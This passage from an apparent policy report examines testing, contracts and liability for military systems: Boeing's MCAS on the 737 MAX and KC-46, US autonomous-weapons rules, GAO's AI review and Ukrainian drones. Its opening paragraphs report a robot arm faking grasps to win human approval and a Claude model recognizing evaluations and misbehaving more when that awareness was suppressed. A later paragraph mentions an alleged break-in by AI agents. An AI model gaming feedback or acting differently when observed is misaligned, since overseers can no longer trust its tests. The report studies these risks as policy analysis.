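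Feedback can even cause the fault. In another experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping objects. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. A targeting system that learns from officers' approval might likewise learn to produce convincing targets rather than correct ones. More rounds of feedback from the same officers would make the problem worse.

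Some models also behave differently when they appear to recognize a test. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness. Retraining may not help much, because safety training can correct a model's behavior on familiar tasks but not on others.

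Rare errors are hard to find even when users would recognize them. If a system misidentifies one friendly flight in 20,000, roughly the Patriot's rate, there is about a 95 percent chance that it will make no such error in 1,000 flights. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once, testers would need about 60,000 flights, more than the coalition flew in the Iraq campaign. Simulation can supply many more trials, but only of situations that its designers thought to include.

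Ding's argument still applies to much of a military AI system. Soldiers can tell its builders when its screens, alarms or off switch are confusing. They can also report obvious mistakes, which a team that works in short cycles can fix sooner. For hidden faults, the builders need other evidence, such as tests in unfamiliar conditions, records of how they trained the model, and attempts by outsiders to make it fail. Gathering this evidence takes time that a fast release schedule may not allow. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Ding instead wants faster development because it lets users find and correct faults before they cause accidents.

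## One flight-control function on an airliner and a tanker

The Patriot has no civilian version, so its history can't show whether a company selling to the public would have handled the same software better. Boeing's aircraft allow a closer comparison because the company put versions of one flight-control function on both an airliner, the 737 MAX, and an Air Force refueling tanker, the KC-46. The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), automatically pushes the nose down when it points too steeply upward. The airliner's version lacked safeguards that the tanker's had, and it helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people.

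### How the airliner's version failed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and they tended to lift the nose in some extreme maneuvers. If the nose rises too far, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It activated based on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

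MCAS also became more powerful during development. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that each activation would move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees. The version that went into service could move it 2.5 degrees.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes both accidents. On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight, but a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer with two switches. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The following day another crew took off in the same plane, and MCAS pushed the nose down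 more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after takeoff. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

Boeing had relied on pilots to catch such a fault. *Before 737 MAX, Boeing’s Flight-Control System Included Key Safeguards* (Sider and Tangel, 2019) reports that Boeing's engineers decided crews would quickly recognize a misfire as a "runaway stabilizer," an emergency with a well-known procedure. But a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Many airline pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had removed references to it from their training material.

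The Lion Air crash had causes besides the software. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

### The race with Airbus

Boeing launched the MAX in August 2011, when Airbus was winning over airlines with a new fuel-efficient jet of similar size. In the House committee's report, its Democratic staff found that pressure to compete with Airbus led to "extensive efforts to cut costs" and keep to the schedule, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). They also found that FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

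Pilot training is the clearest link between this rivalry and the handling of MCAS. Airlines save money if pilots of older 737s can switch to a new model after a short computer course, without simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training, so Boeing had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about how MCAS worked.

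This is better evidence of commercial pressure than most of the AI companies' record, because it connects a rival's product to a contract term and then to a specific concealment. Commercial pressure explains the single sensor less well. Boeing told Sider and Tangel that it wasn't aware of anyone considering two sensors when its engineers designed the MAX's version. Other systems on earlier 737s had also relied on one sensor, so the engineers may have used one as much out of habit as because they were rushed.

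### The tanker's version

Boeing developed MCAS for military tankers around the early 2000s. The tankers were modified 767 airliners, and the refueling pods under their wings added lift that could raise the nose. One person familiar with the design told Sider and Tangel that engineers deliberately limited the system's power so that pilots could recover if it misfired. "You don't want the solution to be worse than the initial problem," this person said. Tanker engineers later suggested MCAS to the MAX team.

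| | 737 MAX as first sold | KC-46 | 737 MAX after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | One | Two, compared | Two, compared |
| Pushes per activation | Could repeat | One | One |
| If the pilot pulls back on the controls | MCAS stays active | MCAS disengages | Pilot overrides MCAS |

Boeing's redesign therefore gave the airliner roughly the protections that the tanker already had.

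### Did the military buyer make the difference?

A source with knowledge of the MAX's system told CNN (2019) that the US military had required the tanker's safeguards. Before the accidents, the Air Force already had a strict rule against designs in which one faulty sensor can make a system fail, and its senior officials met with Boeing soon after the Lion Air crash to confirm that the KC-46 complied. The Air Force also reviewed its emergency training in 2019, although it did not fly the MAX, according to Air Force Magazine.

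The history of the design makes it harder to credit the US Air Force. Boeing had delivered tankers with the first version of MCAS to Italy and Japan by 2011, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing’s 767 Tankers Also Use Augmented Pitch System* (2019). Boeing won the KC-46 contract in February of that year, so the Air Force inherited much of the idea. Italy and Japan were also military buyers, but none of these accounts describes either asking for a second sensor. The person who spoke to Sider and Tangel called the safeguards "a choice" by the engineers. The tanker's more advanced flight computers also made it easier to compare sensors.

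The tanker was also subject to civilian rules. Boeing's engineers devised MCAS partly to meet FAA standards, and the FAA certified the KC-46's basic airframe in 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Pegasus*. The FAA had also accepted MCAS on the MAX with one sensor, so its approval alone can't explain the tanker's better design. The military rule might explain it, but so might the engineers' judgment or the different computers. Boeing says the two systems "are not directly comparable."

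Boeing competed with Airbus in both markets. Northrop Grumman won a tanker contract in 2008 with an Airbus design, Boeing protested, and the Pentagon reran the competition, which Boeing won. Boeing kept the safeguards on the tanker despite this rivalry, although it had designed them before that contest. The Air Force also had no equivalent of Southwest's discount, which penalized Boeing if regulators treated a new system as significant.

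The pair therefore offers only weak evidence that military buyers are more careful. It is better evidence for rules like a ban on letting one faulty sensor take over the stabilizer, which would have ruled out the original MAX design whether an air force or a civilian regulator had enforced it.

### Tankers with known faults

The Air Force was much less strict about the equipment that makes the KC-46 a tanker. On older tankers, an operator looks through a window at the back and steers a rigid pipe, called a boom, into the receiving aircraft. On the KC-46, the operator sits near the cockpit and works from cameras and a three-dimensional display called the remote vision system. In certain light the picture washes out or goes dark, and the operator can't always judge depth. The boom may then scrape the other aircraft without anyone on the tanker noticing. Such damage can make a stealth aircraft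 easier for radar to detect.

The boom is also too stiff. Pilots of lighter aircraft, such as the F-16, need extra thrust to push against it, and their planes can lunge forward when it gives way. The Air Force classifies these problems with the boom and the vision system as Category 1 deficiencies, which can cause death, severe injury or major damage.

Testers found these faults in 2017 and 2018, but the Air Force began accepting tankers in January 2019. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022) explains that the Air Force kept buying them by reclassifying later batches as low-rate production, so it did not have to finish operational testing first. In 2020, DOT&E decided not to issue its final report until it had tested a corrected vision system. Commanders could still deploy the plane with restrictions, according to DOT&E's *KC-46A Pegasus*. As with the F-35, the Pentagon bought most of the fleet while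 observing the legal limit on production.

The faults have caused damage. Task & Purpose's *Air Force faults crew in second tanker accident that tore off boom* (2026) reports four accidents since 2022 in which the boom's nozzle stuck in a fighter. Two tore the boom off in flight, and the four together caused about $32 million in damage. Investigators blamed the crews for the 2024 and 2025 accidents, though they acknowledged in the latest report that the known flaw was relevant. A different investigating officer cleared the crew in one of the 2022 accidents and blamed the boom's controls.

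As of February 2026, one critical deficiency in the boom and two in the vision system remained open, according to GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026). Defense Daily's *Mitigation Or Fix Of Five Cat 1 KC-46A Deficiencies Needed* puts the total at five. Officials first promised the new vision system for 2023, but the Air Force now expects to start fielding it in early 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Plan Vows Readiness Boost but Vision System Slips to 2028*. On November 24, 2026, the Pentagon ordered the last 15 tankers under the original contract for $2.81 billion. Boeing had by then delivered 116 of the planned 188, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF*. The Air Force's independent testers have still not given a final verdict on the tanker.

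The Air Force had a reasonable case for accepting the planes. Its older KC-135 tankers were about 60 years old on average in 2022, and the KC-46 can refuel nearly all the aircraft types it was meant to serve, with some restrictions. The Air Force also acted quickly on some dangers to people aboard. When cargo locks came loose on test flights in 2019, it barred cargo and passengers until Boeing redesigned the locks, which took about three months.

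Still, the case fits poorly with the idea that armed forces mainly neglect faults that harm outsiders. The vision system and boom are essential to the tanker's main job, and the Air Force kept buying the plane for years while both were defective. The Air Force had an aging fleet to replace and only one supplier under contract. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it accepted the faults because China was about to field a better tanker.

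### What each failure cost Boeing

Boeing has lost money on the KC-46 because of the terms of its contract. The Air Force considered the project low-risk because the tanker combined an existing airliner with mostly mature military technology, and it set a price ceiling of $4.9 billion for development. The government paid 60% of costs above the target and Boeing paid 40% until the price reached the ceiling, after which Boeing paid all further costs. The contract also required Boeing to correct deficiencies at no extra charge. By January 2026 the company had lost roughly $8 billion, according to Defense One's *Boeing takes $565m hit on KC-46 tanker* (2026). *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge* (Everstine, 2026) puts the overrun at $9.55 billion.

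The legal penalties for the MAX were smaller. Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department was worth $2.5 billion, but most of that was compensation for airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, and $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent fraud. A second deal, in 2025, required Boeing to pay or invest $1.1 billion, including another $243.6 million fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission had separately fined the company $200 million for misleading investors. Boeing settled most of the families' lawsuits, usually for undisclosed amounts. In November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one Ethiopian Airlines passenger.

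Together, the two criminal agreements cost Boeing less than half of what it lost on the KC-46. The largest cost of the crashes came from the market and regulators. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and in January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, much of it in compensation to airlines and extra production costs. The totals are not directly comparable because the tanker losses include the ordinary expense of building a difficult aircraft. Still, a defense supplier can lose a lot of money on a bad product, which complicates the claim that suppliers have little to fear.

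Unlike a lawsuit, a fixed-price contract can make a supplier pay for a fault before anyone is hurt. But it penalizes only failure to meet the contract, so a danger the contract doesn't cover may cost the supplier nothing. It also gives a supplier that is already losing money a reason to avoid tests that might show more work is needed.

The Air Force also weakened the penalty. In 2016 it accepted Boeing's proposed stiffness for the boom without fully testing it, so the government had to pay for the boom's redesign. It had been withholding 20 percent of payments until Boeing fixed the faults, but in April 2020 it released $882 million of that to help the company through the pandemic. In 2022 GAO warned that the Air Force was about to take financial responsibility for the new vision system before showing that its technology was mature. The Air Force rejected GAO's recommendation to test a prototype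 in realistic conditions first.

In July 2025 the Air Force announced that it would buy 75 more KC-46s without a competition. The service's vice chief told senators in March 2026 that it won't sign the contract until Boeing fixes some of the deficiencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Contract for Extra KC-46s Until Deficiencies Are Fixed*. That condition gives Boeing a new reason to finish the repairs. But its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called the original deal a "bad contract" and wants to make money on the next one. Boeing may have concluded that it should charge more, which would not necessarily lead to more testing.

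### When troops and civilians cannot sue

The families of the MAX passengers could sue Boeing, but three court decisions leave people harmed by a military system with fewer options.

A 1946 law allowed people to sue the federal government for negligence, but in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover injuries to service members "incident to service." The injured and their families receive military benefits instead. Rudolph Feres, a soldier, had died in a barracks fire that his widow blamed on a defective heating plant. In a companion case, an Army surgeon had left a 30-inch towel in a soldier's abdomen. Since 2019 Congress has let the Pentagon pay claims for medical malpractice, but that exception does not cover defective weapons.

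Families can still try to sue the manufacturer, as relatives of Marines killed in the 2022 Osprey crash in California did in 2024. Their main obstacle is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived the impact when his CH-53D crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983, but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. A jury awarded the father $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

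The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court sent the case back so the appeals court could make sure it had applied this test properly. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that military designs involve trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness that juries should not second-guess, and that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that Congress had repeatedly declined to give contractors such a defense.

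If the KC-46's stiff boom injured a crew member, Boeing could point out that the Air Force had approved its stiffness and knew of the danger. Boeing would have trouble meeting the second condition for the vision system, because the contract called for a clear view in all lighting conditions and the system did not provide one. Repeated orders might still help the company there. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the government had approved a design when it reordered a part it knew was defective.

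The third condition gives suppliers good reason to disclose dangers they know about, but little reason to look for more. A company that skips a test may have nothing to report, and it can keep its protection if it meets the other conditions. This is a weakness when the condition is applied to AI, because many dangerous faults in AI appear only when someone searches for them.

A company might get less protection for a commercial AI model than for a custom weapon. Scalia wrote that if an official ordered stock helicopters by model number, the government would have no significant interest in which way their hatches opened. By the same reasoning, a company that sells the Pentagon much the same model it sells to everyone could have trouble showing that officials approved the feature that failed, even if the contract allows "any lawful use." But the defense might cover a model if officials specify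 how to retrain it for targeting.

Foreign civilians have the weakest legal position. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the 290 dead sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air defense system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. The 1946 law excludes claims arising from combat in wartime, and the court held that this covered the conflict in the Persian Gulf, although Congress had never declared war. It also held that the government owes no duty of reasonable care to the people against whom it directs force in combat, even when it attacks them by mistake. The court dismissed the claim against the companies because it would have imposed that duty indirectly.

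In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. The money came from taxpayers, and the payment gave the companies that built Aegis no reason to test it differently. *Koohi* binds only federal courts in the western states, but it suggests that a company whose AI led an officer to bomb the wrong building would have a strong defense.

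### The lawsuits against AI companies

AI companies that sell to the public have no comparable shield. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, under California's law against unfair business practices. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

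Other suits concern injuries to individual users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They also allege that the company cut months of planned safety tests for its GPT-4o model to one week so that it could release the model before a Google launch. If a court accepts that claim, the case will link competition, a shortened test and an injury more directly than any of the newspaper reports on OpenAI's testing.

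Lawsuits can also discourage caution. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A company's lawyers may therefore warn it about agreeing with rivals to delay a model, as well as about releasing one too early.

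### Has liability changed testing?

There is little direct evidence that it has in either sector. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many tests suppliers planned and completed before and after *Boyle*, or on whether AI companies lengthened their tests after the first suits.

Some companies have changed their products after being sued. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines filed their case. In November 2025, Character.AI, which faced several suits over harm to teenagers, stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both changes came amid bad publicity and pressure from regulators, and neither shows whether the companies now test new models for longer. California's suit can't have caused OpenAI's slowdown in August or its decision to shelve a model in September, because the state filed it later, though fear of such a suit might have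 contributed.

Boeing's record after the crashes is also discouraging. It redesigned MCAS, but the FAA required that before the MAX could fly again. In January 2024, three years after the first criminal settlement, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The cause was a manufacturing fault, not a skipped design test, but it suggests that billions of dollars in penalties and losses had not made Boeing careful throughout its business.

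The best measurement comes from small private planes. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against their manufacturers once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that the end of manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident. They attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care when they could no longer sue. The result is a reason not to assume that more liability always means more safety. But the study measured accidents in old planes, not testing of new ones. Private owners can also repair or sell their planes, while soldiers usually have to use whatever the Army issues.

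If lawsuits restrain AI companies, forecasts based on those companies' behavior could be too optimistic about military suppliers, which face fewer lawsuits. There is too little evidence to say by how much. Contract penalties may provide some of the same restraint, but only for faults that the buyer thought to forbid and is willing to penalize.

Lawsuits may be more useful as a source of information. They can force a company to hand over test plans, schedules and internal warnings, as the House committee's investigation did when it obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others. The cases against OpenAI could produce the first reliable count of safety tests that a lab planned and then skipped. When a court dismisses a suit over a weapon before trial, as it did in *Koohi*, the suit produces no such record.

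## Autonomous weapons in the United States, Ukraine and China

Most evidence about how armed forces test autonomous weapons comes from written policy, audits and combat, because courts have produced little. The United States, Ukraine and China face different kinds of pressure. The United States is arming for a possible war with China. Ukraine has been fighting a much larger invader since 2022 and needs weapons within weeks. China is also preparing for a possible war, but it last fought a major one in 1979. Outsiders see little of its testing. If pressure from an enemy always made armed forces careless, Ukraine's should be the most careless of the three.

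### Which weapons need senior approval

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The directive's most recent public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If a soldier marks one tank on a screen and a drone follows it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If she sends the drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, it is autonomous, because a model of tank doesn't count as a specific group.

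An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Because these officials can block a weapon's development or fielding, their power is, on paper, stronger than DOT&E's.

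At the first review, the officials check that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The weapon must also finish its attack within a set time and area, or stop or get an operator's input, and its design must account for risks to anyone who is not a target. At the second review, they check that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended, and that someone will watch for changes that could make it fail. The reviews cover harm to bystanders, which the laws on operational and live-fire testing mostly leave out.

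Four groups of weapons are exempt. The largest is probably semi-autonomous weapons. The others are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers. The exemption for defending bases would probably cover the Patriot, whose automatic mode contributed to the loss of a US Navy jet in 2003. Officials could review such a weapon years before anyone fires it, even though a base under missile attack has no time for long deliberation.

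The directive does not apply to cyberweapons, mines or systems that are not weapons, so software that only suggests targets to a planning staff may fall outside it. A House committee wants the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses a related change that would treat the whole chain of software leading to a strike as a weapon.

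### What the directive requires of testers

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be tested, including those exempt from senior review. On paper, this applies to every purchasing route, including the middle-tier route, whether or not DOT&E oversees the program. Testers must check the hardware and software, try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. Later software changes must be tested to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. In 1991, a partial update made the Patriot's clock error dangerous, which shows why these tests are needed.

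The directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, and programs must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. A single number would make little sense for both a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts trucks, but the vague wording lets a program in a hurry call a short test sufficient. DOT&E is supposed to prevent this by setting standards for operational tests and deciding which updates need more testing, but it now has far fewer staff.

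In cases of "urgent military need," any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The waiver covers the two senior reviews but not the testing requirements. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as copied in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The law also applies to any directive that replaces this one. The notice can include a classified annex, so the public may not learn which weapon it concerns.

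### Reviews that outsiders cannot count

Nobody has published a count of weapons that passed, failed or skipped the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that this could mean that no proposed weapon met the criteria for review, or that those that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a significant loophole and reported that congressional researchers had also found no weapon known to have gone through the review by 2019. The department has since been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

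The directive could have led to more cautious weapon designs even if no weapon was ever reviewed, because program offices may have designed their drones so that an operator always picked the target, partly to avoid the review. But an absence of reviews could also mean that the definitions exempt nearly everything the Pentagon wants to buy. Congress may be able to tell which explanation is right, because a 2024 law requires that it receive reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 defense act added legal reviews to those reports.

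On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It also ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden administration oversight requirements. The deadline for the update was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

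Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He argued that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that after such an incident an ally might stop American forces from using its bases or airspace. An enemy might even try to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. These risks give a military a practical reason to care about harm to foreigners. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organization for drones and other autonomous weapons, had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

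Some in Congress want firmer rules. A Senate committee has approved provisions on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defense bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Putting these requirements in law would matter more than another statement of principle, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive without Congress.

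### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator program in August 2023. She wanted the armed forces to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. The program received about $1 billion over two fiscal years. Replicator's deadline came directly from rivalry with another state, unlike the funding deadline that the Osprey's managers had hurried to meet.

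By August 2025 the Pentagon had received hundreds of drones rather than the thousands it had aimed for, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that some models were unreliable, and others were too expensive or slow to build in large numbers. The department also had trouble finding software that could control many drones at once.

Reuters reported that during a test for the Navy off California that year, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the problems to software failures and human error, and said the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with a software supplier after one of the accidents.

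These failures are some evidence of caution, since testers found the faults before combat and an official stopped paying for the software. The program also missed a very public deadline when it could have declared unfinished drones ready. But much of the shortfall came from cost and slow production, which would have delayed even a reckless buyer. The known faults threatened the boats' own crews or kept the boats from working. Nobody outside the department has seen comparable results on how often Replicator's drones would attack the wrong target.

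In 2025 the Pentagon moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth then announced the larger Autonomous Warfare Command, and that an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for organizing it.

### What GAO learned about ten projects

Congress's auditors examined some current American projects in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. The report reviews "Responsible AI," the Pentagon's program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The program is based on six tenets from the May 2021 memo that Scharre praised, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said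 the department had signaled that its staff should follow the tenets, but they were not formal instructions.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. They were the five main military services, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The projects included software that recognizes targets, processes surveillance and helps with tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the split of answers to two of the questions:

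| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Are the project's requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said that none were |
| Will the system's outputs get continuous monitoring after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |

A team that has looked for risks and found six, as in the first answer, may be in better shape than one that has found none, because the purpose of testing is to find risks. The survey does not show how serious the risks were or whether anyone reduced them. The other two answers are more worrying. Contractors build to requirements, so a safety feature missing from the requirements may never reach the product. If nobody monitors a system after fielding, an accident may be the only warning of a fault.

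All ten had also taken at least one step toward the tenet on governance. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. Some faced practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models provided too little information about their data or algorithms. Without that information, military testers have to judge a model mostly by its behavior.

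Ten projects are weak evidence about the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more. GAO did not pick the ten at random, and it warned that the results do not generalize. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7 to 65 percent of all projects. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so an official who did not know about later monitoring may not have reached that decision yet. The officials were describing their own projects, and GAO did not test the systems.

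The survey also cannot show whether rivalry made anything worse. It ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 AI strategy called for more speed, and GAO has no earlier survey to compare it with. Asking the same questions again would be much more informative.

The rest of the report gives better evidence of neglect. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials in four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during that time. The division that runs the program had authority for ten positions, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill more during a reorganization. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished.

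Competition explains only part of this. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future," but the council had stopped meeting before he took office. Officials blamed other work, some of it also about safety, such as a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage but had done neither by October 22, according to NPR.

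### How Ukrainian units choose drones

Ukraine tests drones much faster. A manufacturer can lend samples to a brigade, whose pilots fly them on a range and then against Russian positions. The defense ministry gives accepted models a stock number and permission for military use, which lets the state buy them in quantity. The government simplified this process in 2023. Units can also buy drones with donated money or choose them through Brave1 Market, an online store run by the government's defense technology program.

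Part of the funding depends on results. Units earn points for strikes they confirm on video and spend them on equipment in the store. In 2025 the BBC reported that destroying a tank earned 40 points and destroying a mobile rocket launcher up to 50. A unit whose drones keep missing earns few points, so it has good reason to switch to another model, and a bad drone can lose its buyers before any official reports on it.

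Ukraine's drone trade is more like a consumer market than the Pentagon's purchasing is, because it has many buyers who can switch suppliers. Competition between suppliers probably makes the drones better at hitting targets, but as in other markets, buyers penalize suppliers only for faults they notice.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small first-person-view drones did not reach their targets. The rate varied with the part of the front and the pilot's skill, and jamming was a major cause of failure. They also estimated that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can fail most of the time and still be worth buying, so a high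 failure rate does not by itself show carelessness.

Developers use AI mainly to overcome jamming. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone on course over the last few hundred meters if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this autonomy raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are rough because they come from wartime experience rather than controlled trials. By Bondar's count, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, only around half a percent of all its drones.

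Under the American directive, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous because a person selects the target. It would need testing but no senior review. The most common uses of AI in both countries' drones may therefore involve less independence than the phrase "autonomous weapon" suggests.

Ukrainian drones need fast updates because Russian forces change their jamming, and developers often revise radios and software within weeks or a few months. A drone would be outdated by the end of a long operational test. The case for quick feedback from users is therefore very strong in Ukraine, and the Patriot's history also supports it.

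### What combat does not test

Combat feedback can replace much of the formal testing of whether a cheap drone works, but it is a poor way to find out whether the drone hits the wrong target. Software guidance over the last few hundred meters matters most when the radio link has failed, and the pilot then loses the video feed too. Unless a second drone is watching, nobody may see that the software switched from a Russian truck to an ambulance beside it. Units that earn points for confirmed strikes have more reason to film their hits than to investigate their misses.

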